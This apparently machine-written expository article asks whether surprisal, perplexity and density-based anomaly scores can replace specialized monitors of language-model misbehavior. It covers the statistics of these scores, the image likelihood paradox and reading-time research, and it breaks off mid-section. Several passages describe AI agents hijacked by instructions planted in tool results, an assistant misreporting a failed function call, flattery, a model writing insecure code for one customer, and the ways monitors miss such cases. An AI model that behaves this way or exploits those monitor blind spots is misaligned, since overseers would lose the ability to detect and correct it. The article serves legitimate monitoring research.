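# Can generic surprise signals replace specialized detectors of anomalous model behavior?

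## What surprise scores and specialized detectors measure

Anomaly detection is the search for observations that do not fit the pattern of the rest. Statisticians and network security engineers have long used it, and researchers now apply it to language models, hoping to notice misbehavior that nobody foresaw. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the tokens before it. It can do this for any text it reads or writes, so researchers can measure how odd a text is with little computation, treating less probable text as odder.

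A *surprise score* is an anomaly score based on how improbable an observation is under a general model, so nobody has to specify in advance what might go wrong. A *specialized detector* takes more work to build. Its builders choose which internal features of the monitored model it reads, train it on examples of a specific problem, or do both. Whether surprise scores can replace specialized detectors matters because no list of possible problems is ever complete.

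Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, argue that any safety specification is incomplete, and their experiments include an example. They tested guard models, separate classifiers trained to label text as safe or unsafe, on runs in which an AI agent obeyed a malicious instruction planted in an email or another tool result. The guard models had no category for that failure. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation were barely better than chance at distinguishing hijacked runs from clean ones, while monitors that judged the agent's actions distinguished them almost perfectly.

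General alarms have their own weakness, which is well known in network security. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) describes signature systems, which match traffic against known attacks, as precise on those attacks but unable to detect new variants. Systems that model normal traffic can catch a new attack, but they raise more false alarms.

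### Surprisal, entropy and perplexity

The *surprisal* of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it:

$$s_t = -\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds 1 bit. Statisticians also call surprisal a log score. Hyndman and Frazier (2026) base a theory of anomalies on it in *Anomaly detection using surprisals*. They define an anomaly as an observation with unusually low probability under a stated model.

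*Entropy* is the surprisal to expect on average, before the token arrives:

$$H = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

If eight horses have equal chances of winning a race, the result carries 3 bits of entropy. If one horse has a chance of 1/2, the next three have 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and the last four have 1/64 each, the entropy drops to 2 bits. Entropy helps us interpret a surprisal. Ten bits is ordinary where the model spread its probability evenly over 1,024 candidates, as it might in the middle of a list of surnames, but at the last word of a proverb it means that something odd has happened.

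For a whole text, the usual measure is *perplexity*, two raised to the power of the average surprisal per token:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = 2^{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} s_t} = P(x_1,\dots,x_N)^{-1/N}$$

We divide by the number of tokens $N$ because total probability falls as a text gets longer, so without this division every long text would look strange. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), interprets perplexity as a weighted branching factor, so a perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

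Three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/8 and 1/1024 have surprisals of 1, 3 and 10 bits. Their average surprisal is 14/3, or about 4.7 bits, and their perplexity is about 25. If the 10-bit token instead appears in a longer text, among 99 tokens of 3 bits each, it raises the average only from 3 to 3.07 bits and the perplexity from 8 to about 8.4. A filter with a perplexity threshold of 9 would let this text through, even though the model gave one of its tokens a probability of about one in a thousand.

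This dilution happens in practice. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) found that perplexity worked well on excessively flattering replies, where many tokens were improbable, but badly on conversations in which an assistant misreported a failed function call, because only a few tokens were improbable. A detector could use the single most surprising token instead of the average, but harmless text often contains rare names, typing errors and serial numbers, which are also surprising.

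Perplexity also depends on the model that scores the text. *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of the same textbook, gives the perplexity of one 1.5-million-word sample of the *Wall Street Journal* under three simple models: 962 for a model that ignores context, 170 for one that uses the previous word, and 109 for one that uses the previous two. A text is therefore improbable only relative to a particular model and its training history. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that the perplexity of statements under OLMo, an open language model, correlated highly with counts of short word sequences in Dolma, a large text corpus. Perplexity therefore measures, to a fair extent, how common the wording is.

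Surprise scores measure how poorly a model predicts its input, not how dangerous that input is. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) uses mean surprisal to score simulated office logs, with one text per employee per day, under a model fine-tuned on data from benign employees. High values "do not, by definition, mean malicious intent". The model predicts calendar entries and personality fields as well as activities, so a day can in principle look suspicious because of lines that record nothing the employee did. Low probability is not even a reliable sign of unfamiliarity, since some image models assign higher probability to unfamiliar pictures than to familiar ones. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review, warns that even knowing exactly how probable each normal observation is (perfect density estimation) does not guarantee good anomaly detection.

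### What a detector scores and what its builders supply

Detectors differ in what they score and in what their builders supply. They may score the input text, the output text, or the model's *activations*, the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing an input. Some builders supply only a general model. Others add a *trusted set*, examples on which they believe the model behaves normally, and others add labeled examples of bad behavior. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, similarly sorted their many detectors by the features each one uses and the rule that turns those features into a score.

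Between the generic and the specialized end lies a good deal of middle ground, and much of the research on anomalous model behavior happens there. Its workhorse is the *Mahalanobis distance*. The builder runs the model on the trusted set, records the activations at some layer, and computes their average $\mu$ and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, a table of how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. The score of a new input with activations $a$ is

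$$d(a) = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(a-\mu)}$$

Suppose a model has two activations, each with average 0 and variance 1, that nearly always rise and fall together (a correlation of 0.9). The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are the same Euclidean distance from the average, but their Mahalanobis distances are about 2.1 and 8.9, because the trusted examples vary much more in the direction of the first point than in the direction of the second.

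This distance is a surprisal in another form. If $f$ is the bell-shaped Gaussian density with average $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, then

$$-\ln f(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(a)^2 + \text{constant}$$

and ranking inputs by distance is the same as ranking them by improbability. Hyndman and Frazier note that the two rankings agree whenever the density has a single peak and elliptical contours, and that they can part ways when it does not. If a trusted set consists of English chat and computer code, its activations may form two separate clusters with the average in the empty space between them. An input that lands in that space resembles neither chat nor code, yet its distance is close to zero.

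The Mahalanobis distance is generic in that nobody has to describe the anomaly, but somebody still makes specialized choices about the layer, the model and the trusted examples, and these can indirectly introduce knowledge of the danger. Feng and colleagues fitted the average and covariance to safe conversations only, but they used the activations of a guard model that had been trained on thousands of unsafe ones. These activations worked better than those of a model without safety training.

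Other designs combine these elements differently. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a few active features out of a large learned set. Its default detector counts, on normal inputs only, how often a feature in one layer accompanies a feature in the layer before, and scores a new input by the average negative log-probability of its transitions. This score is a form of surprisal computed over a chosen set of internal features. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) uses labeled examples to find inputs that the labels do not cover. It computes one average for safe examples and another for unsafe ones, and flags an input that lies far from both.

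| Detector | What it scores | What its builders supply |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of a prompt under an off-the-shelf model | Input text | A general model |
| Perplexity in the experiments of Feng and colleagues | Input and output text | A general model, fine-tuned on safe conversations |
| Mahalanobis distance in the experiments of Johnston and colleagues | Activations | A trusted set |
| Feature transitions in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* | Activations, rewritten as features | Sparse autoencoders and normal inputs |
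| Nearest-class distance in *AdaptiveGuard* | Activations | Labeled safe and unsafe examples |
| Contrast probe of Johnston and colleagues, a small classifier on activations | Activations | Labeled misconceptions and correct statements |
| Guard model of Feng and colleagues | Input and output text | Labeled safe and unsafe conversations |

Having labeled examples can matter more than the choice of features. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) summarized each text by nine numbers that describe how its internal representation changes from layer to layer. A linear classifier trained on these numbers with labeled examples ranked a random hateful text above a random normal one 64.4% of the time. Distance from the normal average, which uses the same nine numbers but only normal texts as a reference, did so 44.4% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The center of the hateful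 group was farther from the normal average, but hateful texts clustered tightly around that center, while normal texts were so widely scattered that many were farther out.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Saghir's percentages are *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) values. AUROC is the chance that a random anomalous example scores above a random normal one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and below 0.5 normal examples tend to score higher than anomalous ones. For example, if three normal texts score 2, 4 and 6 and two anomalous texts score 5 and 7, the anomalous text scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

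A detector also needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. The *false positive rate* is the share of normal examples it flags, and *recall* is the share of anomalous examples it flags. In the toy example, a threshold of 4.5 gives a recall of 100% and a false positive rate of one in three. Raising the threshold to 6.5 removes the false positive but misses half the anomalies. AUROC summarizes performance over all thresholds, including many that produce too many false positives for practical use, so Feng and colleagues report recall at a fixed false positive rate of 1%.

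Even that says little about the alarms an operator will see, because real anomalies are rare. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 10 are attacks, and its detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It catches 9 attacks. It also flags about 1,000 harmless exchanges, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, traces the argument to Stefan Axelsson, who made it about intrusion detection in 2000. In general, if a share $\pi$ of all cases are attacks, the share of alarms that are real, called *precision*, is

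$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{recall}}{\pi \cdot \text{recall} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{false positive rate}}$$

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) applied this formula to measured results in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. One of their detectors had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but it would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one if 2% of sessions contained attacks. If 0.1% did, its precision would fall to 0.4%. In the eleven published evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, so precision figures from such tests do not carry over to a service where attacks are rare.

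The false positive rate depends on what counts as normal. The same detector flagged 11.8% of benign sessions and 38.7% of a harder set of harmless ones. Surprise scores are especially sensitive to this choice because anything new raises them. When Feng and colleagues added Mahalanobis distance to their guard model, with a threshold that flagged 1% of familiar safe chats, the combination flagged 98.4% of harmless chats in Swahili.

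A very low false positive rate is also hard to set. Hyndman and Frazier turn each surprisal into the probability of seeing one at least as large, and flag the observation if that probability falls below a chosen level. That level is then the false positive rate for normal data. To estimate it from observed scores alone, they advise having enough data that about ten observations fall beyond it. A rate of 0.1% therefore requires 10,000 examples. For half the alarms in the example above to be real, the rate would have to be about 0.0009%, and the trusted set would need more than a million examples. Setting the rate with fewer examples requires fitting a curve to the largest scores and extrapolating.

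### Unusual inputs, outputs and processes

An exchange with a language model can be unusual in its input, its output, or the process that links them, and any one of these can be unusual without the others. A harmless question in Swahili is an unusual input to a model whose developers tested it in English, but the answer may be faultless. Feng and colleagues built some of their test sets from strange prompts and others from familiar kinds of prompts with strange replies, such as extreme flattery or an attempt to control the user. A filter that reads only prompts cannot detect the strange replies.

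An output's surprise score depends on which model supplies the probabilities. A model samples tokens from its own probabilities, so unless the operator alters the sampling, the expected surprisal at each step equals the entropy of its distribution, whether the text is harmful or harmless. A model that has learned to write insecure code for one customer will give that code a high probability in the customer's conversations, so the code will get a low surprise score under the model's own probabilities. A useful output score needs a different model as its reference, such as one fine-tuned only on safe conversations.

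The process that produced an output is harder to detect. Two answers can match word for word even if the model worked one out and reached the other by a shortcut that happened to be right. A separate scoring model gives both answers the same surprisal in the same context. *When lookout sees crackle* (2026) quotes a statistical definition of anomaly that fits this case. In 1980, Hawkins described an outlier as an observation so deviant as to suggest that "it was generated by a different mechanism". He treated the improbable value as a clue to the different mechanism. Language model researchers use the term *mechanistic anomaly* for an output that the model produced by a different internal process than the one behind its normal outputs, but the text of such an output may contain no clue.

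Activations are the obvious place to look for a change in how a model produces its output, since they are traces of that process. But they also change with the topic, language and length of the input. Johnston and colleagues hypothesize that anomalous examples produce internal behavior that is a statistical outlier among normal examples. Their detectors depend on this hypothesis, which can fail in two ways. A new topic can push activations far from the trusted average while the model works as it always does, and a different process can leave them well inside the normal range.

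## Image models that find unfamiliar pictures more likely

### Turning surprisal into a probability

Statistics offers a good argument for surprise scores. It rests on the score that Hyndman and Frazier derive from each surprisal $s_i$, the probability of one at least as large:

$$p_i = \Pr(S \ge s_i)$$

where $S$ is the surprisal of a random normal observation. Data with hundreds of variables thus reduce to a single list of numbers.

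The model that supplies the surprisals may be wrong. Hyndman and Frazier estimate $p_i$ by the share of observed surprisals that are at least as large as $s_i$, and this share depends only on how the model ranks the observations. If the data follow a bell curve and the analyst assumes heavier tails around the same center, the model's densities are wrong but its ranking is right, so the estimates still work. Their theorem requires the true surprisal to rise strictly with the model's surprisal above some level. Then, with probability $1-\delta$, every estimate in that tail lies within

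$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the truth, where $n$ is the number of observations. The band is wide. With 1,000 observations and 95% confidence it is 0.043 on either side, more than four times a threshold of 0.01, and narrowing it to 0.001 takes about 1.8 million observations.

For scarcer data, Hyndman and Frazier fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest tenth of the surprisals. This version requires a smooth tail and about 50 surprisals to fit. The theory for both versions assumes independent observations. Both can fail if the model puts the improbable regions in the wrong places, for example if it has one peak where the data have two. As a check, they suggest comparing the most surprising observations under two plausible models.

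With a suitable model, the method finds anomalies that simpler rules miss. In one simulation, 990 normal points formed two clusters and 10 anomalies lay in the gap between them. The Pareto version caught 96% of the anomalies on average and flagged 0.3% of the normal points, while a rule based on distance from the median caught none of the anomalies.

However, the guarantee covers false positives and not recall, because it doesn't describe where anomalies come from. Hyndman and Frazier define an anomaly as any improbable observation, whereas an operator usually wants to catch an *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input, which is drawn from a different source than the data taken as normal. If that source produces inputs to which the model assigns high probability, they are OOD but not anomalies by Hyndman and Frazier's definition.

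### House numbers under a model of photographs

In 2018, image researchers found models that assigned a higher *likelihood* to unfamiliar pictures than to familiar ones. Likelihood is the probability or density that a model assigns to an input, so a high likelihood is a low surprisal. Christopher Bishop had proposed in 1994 to detect novel inputs by their low density, and by 2018 neural networks could estimate the density of whole images.

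Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested the proposal with Glow, a *normalizing flow*. A flow is an invertible network that turns a picture into a vector of Gaussian noise, which lets it compute the exact density of any picture. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. The average surprisal was 3.464 bits per dimension for new CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.389 for the house numbers. Each picture has 3,072 dimensions (three color values for each of 1,024 pixels), so the average house number was about 3,300 bits *less* surprising than the average new photograph of the kind Glow was trained on.

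The reversal went only one way, since a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood than house numbers. Besides flows such as Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues saw the reversal in variational autoencoders and in PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, much as a language model predicts tokens. It was present throughout Glow's training, so stopping early would not have prevented it.

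Newer models still have this problem. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, found it in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, measured an AUROC of 0.026 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN with a more recent flow, which means the photograph was more surprising than the house number in about 97% of pairs.

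### Density without probability

Part of the explanation is the difference between density and probability. The probability that a sample falls in a region is roughly the density there times the region's volume, and in many dimensions volume can matter far more than density.

Take a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, where every coordinate is independent with average 0 and variance 1. The log density at the center exceeds the log density at a point $x$ by

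$$\log f(0) - \log f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x\rVert^2$$

The squared length $\lVert x\rVert^2$ of a random sample averages 1,000, so the center has a log density about 500 nats higher than a typical sample (a nat is the unit of surprisal for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). Yet the chance that a sample falls within 20 of the center is below $10^{-68}$, because the volume at distance $r$ grows as $r^{999}$. This growth outweighs the falling density until $r$ reaches about 31.6, and nearly all samples lie close to that distance.

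A surprisal threshold would never flag the center of the Gaussian. Every sample is at least as surprising as the center, so the center's tail probability is 1, the most normal score possible. At a threshold of 0.01, Hyndman and Frazier's method would flag 1% of normal samples, as intended, but would still miss this input, which the Gaussian essentially never produces.

The *typicality test*, which Nalisnick and other coauthors proposed in 2019, flags inputs that are too likely as well as inputs that are too unlikely. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, give the condition for accepting a batch of $N$ inputs as normal:

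$$\left| H + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(x_n) \right| \le \epsilon$$

Here $H$ is the entropy (average surprisal) of the normal data, and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance. In the Gaussian example, the log densities of single samples have a standard deviation of about 22 nats. The log density at the center is 500 nats from the average, so the test easily flags it.

The test assumes that anomalous inputs have unusually high or low likelihoods. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, point out that data from a very different source can have an ordinary likelihood. In the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, for example, a vector whose first coordinate is 31.6 and whose other 999 coordinates are zero has the average log density, but typical samples look nothing like it.

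### Simple pictures and common backgrounds

Pictures of house numbers are also simpler than photographs of animals and vehicles. In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) scored a dozen image collections with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. Images of a single flat color had the highest likelihood and random noise the lowest. When they averaged noise images over larger and larger blocks, making the images plainer, the likelihood rose at each step. An image's file size after lossless compression, a rough measure of complexity, had a correlation below −0.9 with its likelihood under models trained on CIFAR-10.

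Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem explain why with a standard identity. If inputs come from a source $Q$, their average surprisal under a model $P_\theta$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[-\log p_\theta(x)\right] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta) + H(Q)$$

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how badly the model fits the source, which is what a detector should measure. The second is the entropy of the source, which does not depend on the model. A source with low entropy can therefore look unsurprising even when the model fits it badly.

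Suppose that normal data consist of the letter *a* a quarter of the time and otherwise one of 768 rarer symbols, each with probability 1/1024. The letter has a surprisal of 2 bits, the other symbols have 10, and the average is 8. If a faulty source produces only *a*, its average surprisal is 2 bits even under a perfect model of the normal data, and all of it comes from the KL term. Surprisal then detects the faulty source with an AUROC of 0.125, because the faulty source never scores higher than the normal one and ties with it a quarter of the time. Language models can similarly give anomalous text a lower surprisal than normal text.

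Serrà and colleagues correct for complexity by subtracting the compressed length $L(x)$, in bits per dimension, from the surprisal:

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p_\theta(x) - L(x)$$

A picture scores higher when a general-purpose image compressor describes it better relative to the trained model. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, the correction raised the AUROC from 0.083 to 0.950. It assumes that the compressor can stand in for a universal model, one that favors no particular kind of image. It also assumes that the compressor does better, relative to the model, on anomalies than on normal pictures, which may not hold when the anomalies resemble the training data. On CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other objects, the AUROC under PixelCNN++ (an improved PixelCNN) rose only from 0.526 to 0.535.

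Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found this problem in bacterial DNA. Researchers discover new classes of bacteria every year, and a classifier trained on known classes will wrongly assign them to one of those. Ren and colleagues trained a sequence model on 250-letter fragments from 10 known classes and tested it on 60 classes discovered after 2016. The raw likelihood had an AUROC of 0.626. Much of the variation in likelihood came from a fragment's share of the letters G and C, which differs widely among bacteria but does not reliably separate known classes from new ones. The share of black pixels was a similar background statistic in images of clothing and handwritten digits, and its correlation with likelihood was 0.85.

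Their remedy is a *likelihood ratio*. They train a second, background model on the same data after replacing a share of the letters at random, typically 10% to 20%, which is meant to destroy the meaningful patterns and leave the broad statistics intact. The score is

$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log p_\theta(x) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x)$$

where $p_{\theta_0}$ is the background model and a low value suggests an unfamiliar input. On the bacteria, the AUROC rose from 0.626 to 0.755, a real gain that still leaves about a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN it rose from 0.095 to about 0.93.

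The derivation assumes that an input splits into independent background and meaningful parts, and that both models capture the background equally well. The method also requires choosing how much to corrupt the data. Ren and colleagues tuned this amount on other unfamiliar data, such as bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016, though they show that simulated anomalies can be used instead. Tuning this way gives the detector some information about what anomalies look like.

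Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show that the likelihood ratio and the complexity correction both subtract a second model's log-likelihood. The ratio uses a background model and the correction uses a compressor. Subtracting any second model's log-likelihood cancels the entropy of the incoming data on average, leaving only a difference between two KL divergences. The detector's success depends on which second model is used.

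### Thin regions and arbitrary coordinates

Entropy does not explain why an image model never generates house numbers despite giving them such high density. Kamkari and colleagues propose that the region containing these images has high density but is so thin that it holds almost no probability. Natural images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. A point's *local intrinsic dimension* is the number of directions in which data vary around it, and it is smaller for simple images.

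They illustrate this with a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. The normal component is a flat disk, with spread $\sigma$ in two directions and a tiny thickness $\varepsilon$ in the third. The other component is a needle, with spread $\sigma$ in one direction and $\varepsilon$ in two, and the model assigns it only a small share $\delta$ of the probability. The density at the center of the needle exceeds the density at the center of the disk by a factor of about

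$$\frac{\delta\,\sigma}{\varepsilon}$$

With $\sigma = 1$, $\delta = 10^{-6}$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-9}$, the needle is about 1,000 times as dense as the disk, but only one sample in a million comes from it. This also explains why the reversal happens in only one direction. If the unfamiliar data varied in more directions than the normal data, a high density over that data would add up to a large probability, and the model would generate such pictures.

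The detector by Kamkari and colleagues accepts an input as normal only if its likelihood and its local intrinsic dimension are both high. They assume that anomalies with high likelihood have a lower dimension than normal data. This assumption doesn't explain why images of house numbers in particular get high likelihoods. For that, they draw on earlier findings that flows mainly learn correlations between neighboring pixels, which unrelated images may share.

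Le Lan and Dinh raise a more basic objection: density depends on the units and coordinates in which somebody records the data. Suppose a factory makes cubes whose sides are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 centimeter. Recorded by side length, every cube has the same density. Recorded by volume, a cube with a side of 0.1 has a density 81 times that of a cube with a side of 0.9, because taking the cube squeezes small sides together and spreads large ones apart. In general, an invertible change of coordinates $f$ changes the density to

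$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}$$

The cubes are the same and no information is lost, so a sound detector should flag the same cubes in both records. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under weak conditions, some choice of coordinates gives every point the same density, so neither the surprisal threshold nor the typicality test can tell points apart. Other choices reverse the density ranking, even if they change only one dimension. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that anomaly detection always needs assumptions beyond the density, and that researchers should state them.

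This argument applies to continuous data. A one-to-one recoding of discrete items leaves each item's probability unchanged, so the objection does not apply to a language model's probabilities for token sequences. It also cannot fully explain the image results, because Ren and colleagues treated pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255 and their PixelCNN++ model still ranked photographs and house numbers in the wrong order. The objection does apply to a density fitted to a network's activations, but not to a likelihood ratio, where the change in volume is the same in both densities and cancels.

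Researchers still disagree about how much of the paradox a perfect model would show. If the source of CIFAR-10 never produces house numbers, a perfect model would assign them zero probability and therefore infinite surprisal. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that the finite values seen in practice suggest that poor fit is part of the cause. An experiment by Kim and Yoon still supports a large role for entropy. They added faint random noise to the house numbers but not to the photographs. Once the standard deviation of the noise passed about 0.01, the AUROC was close to 1, although the model had not changed.

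### Repairs, and data that rarely need them

Kim and Yoon also compared the main repairs on one type of flow, and the table gives some of their AUROC values. The first collection in each heading is the normal one. CelebA contains celebrity faces, MNIST contains handwritten digits, and FashionMNIST contains items of clothing.

| Score | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CelebA | SVHN / CIFAR-10 | MNIST / FashionMNIST |
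|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.026 | 0.635 | 0.997 | 0.979 |
| Complexity correction | 0.794 | 0.625 | 0.991 | 0.341 |
| Typicality of the likelihood | 0.887 | 0.363 | 0.994 | 0.969 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.851 | 0.702 | 0.964 | 0.087 |
| Kim and Yoon's method | 0.992 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Similarity alone | 0.995 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Each of the three older repairs works on the well-known pair of datasets but fails badly on at least one other pair. An operator cannot tell which repair will help without knowing in advance whether the anomalies will be simpler or more complex than normal data.

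Kim and Yoon's own method uses a pretrained image classifier to compare each input's internal features with those of stored normal images. The less an input resembles its closest match, the more noise the method adds before computing the flow's likelihood. The noise raises the entropy of unfamiliar inputs, which restores the expected order. But on these pairs the detection comes from the classifier's specialized features. Similarity to the stored images does slightly better without the flow, as the last row of the table shows. A variant that gives the flow only noise of the chosen strength, without the picture, also works, with an AUROC of 0.994 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

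Kim and Yoon tested whether the likelihood contributes anything by replacing the real similarities with artificial ones that had an AUROC of only about 0.76. Combining these with the likelihood gave an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.82. But they ran this test with SVHN as the normal data, where the likelihood alone exceeds 0.99, so adding the weak similarities made detection worse than using the likelihood alone.

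Outside raw images, the reversal seems uncommon. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, trained a simple flow on each of 47 tabular datasets, where each observation is a row of measurements. The AUROC of the flow's likelihood fell below 0.5 on only one dataset, yeast, where it was 0.465. Most of the 13 competing methods also fell below 0.5 on that dataset. The flow's average AUROC of 0.858 was the highest of all the methods.

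Kim and colleagues use a stricter definition of a counterintuitive result, under which most competitors must beat the likelihood by a clear margin. No dataset met this definition, but it was hard to meet. In their main analysis the margin was at least 0.3, and no competitor led by more than 0.17 on any dataset. The count of one reversal in 47 is therefore better evidence.

Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between tables and images to dimension and correlation. Most of the tables have fewer than 100 columns, and the columns are less redundant than neighboring pixels. The estimated intrinsic dimension of CIFAR-10 is 0.4% of its number of color values, while that of a table of satellite measurements is 42% of its number of columns. When they compressed images to fewer components, the reversal weakened but did not disappear. For CIFAR-100 against SVHN, the AUROC rose from 0.084 with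 1,024 components to 0.349 with 30.

Replacing pixels with *embeddings*, the activations of a pretrained network, helped more. On ten sets of image and text embeddings, the flow's AUROC never fell below chance (0.5), though it was only 0.501 on film reviews. The flow beat the other neural network methods on nine of the ten sets. These results are relevant to flows fitted to a language model's activations. The flow is a general model of probability, but the choice of embedding determines which differences between inputs it can detect.

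### Detectors that use a classifier

If likelihood measures the wrong thing, an operator might instead use the internal features or confidence of a classifier trained on the normal data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that these detectors also measure the wrong thing. They are meant to find inputs that come from a different source, but feature distance measures whether an input produces unusual features, and low confidence measures whether the classifier is unsure which known label to choose.

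A classifier learns only the differences that help separate its classes. Li and colleagues trained one on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Separating the three classes did not require learning what distinguishes a dog from a cat, and the Mahalanobis distance of the classifier's features detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. Even when the features contain the relevant difference, a general distance mixes it with many irrelevant ones. In tests with larger classifiers, keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But finding those directions required examples of the anomalies, and directions chosen for one kind of anomaly worsened detection of other kinds.

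A classifier's confidence is an unreliable sign of whether an image is unfamiliar. A normal photograph of several objects has several correct labels, so the classifier assigns it low confidence. Confidence scores separated such photographs from images of unfamiliar classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Many unfamiliar images also receive high confidence. At thresholds that accepted 95% of normal images, the detectors accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

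Li and colleagues extend the criticism to likelihood. What a detector should estimate is the probability that an input $x$ comes from another source, and by Bayes' rule

$$p(\mathrm{OOD}\mid x) \propto \frac{p(x\mid \mathrm{OOD})}{p(x)}$$

A model of normal data supplies only the denominator of the likelihood ratio between anomalies and normal data. In one example, normal values follow a bell curve centered at 0 and anomalies follow one centered at 2, both with variance 1. A perfect model of the normal data ranks values by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of about 0.855. A much less accurate model, centered far below 0, detects anomalies better because it ranks higher values as more anomalous, which gives an AUROC of 0.921.

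This example depends on knowing where the anomalies are. If they were centered on −2, the absurd model's AUROC would fall to 0.079, while the perfect model's would stay at 0.855. The accurate density is the sensible choice for an operator who doesn't know which side the anomalies will be on. Li and colleagues have shown that knowledge of the anomalies can be more useful than an accurate density, but not that the density is useless.

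Their evidence about features must be qualified in a similar way. To find the best result any detector could get from a set of features, they trained a linear classifier on both normal and unfamiliar examples and called its remaining error irreducible. For the largest model they tested, this error was just over 5% on a difficult collection. But a linear classifier cannot isolate anomalies that lie between two normal clusters, as in Hyndman and Frazier's simulation, so a nonlinear detector might do better. The low error also means that this model's features contain most of the information needed to detect unfamiliar examples. Existing detectors do not extract all of it because they have to work without examples of the anomalies.

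One of their language tests is also weaker evidence against using confidence as an alarm than it seems. They trained a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another and found that its confidence hardly ever flagged examples from SNLI, a different dataset. SNLI poses the same task with the same three labels, so the model may have been confident because it was right. An operator would want an alarm there only if a new data source matters even when the answers are still good.

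Feature distances succeed when the features happen to suit the anomaly. Kim and Yoon's similarity score, which used a network pretrained on a large and varied collection of images, had an AUROC of 0.995 on the pair where likelihood had 0.026. In Ren and colleagues' test on bacteria, the features came from a classifier trained only on the ten known classes, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.525, compared with 0.626 for the raw likelihood and 0.755 for the likelihood ratio.

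## Where word surprisal matches human difficulty with a sentence and where it falls short

Psycholinguists have compared surprisal with how long people spend reading each word. Reading time measures difficulty independently of any language model, so researchers can test whether a word's improbability fully explains how much it slows readers, or whether equally improbable words can slow them by very different amounts. Reading time does not identify misbehavior, however, and the sentences that slow readers most are grammatical and harmless.

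### Surprisal theory

John Hale proposed *surprisal theory* in 2001, and Roger Levy generalized it in 2008. According to the theory, the difficulty of a word rises linearly with its surprisal $s_t$. Leaving aside word length and similar influences, the time a reader spends on word $t$ is

$$RT_t = a + b\,s_t$$

The slope $b$ is a fixed number of milliseconds per bit. A fall in probability from 1/2 to 1/4 should therefore add as much reading time as a fall from 1/1000 to 1/2000.

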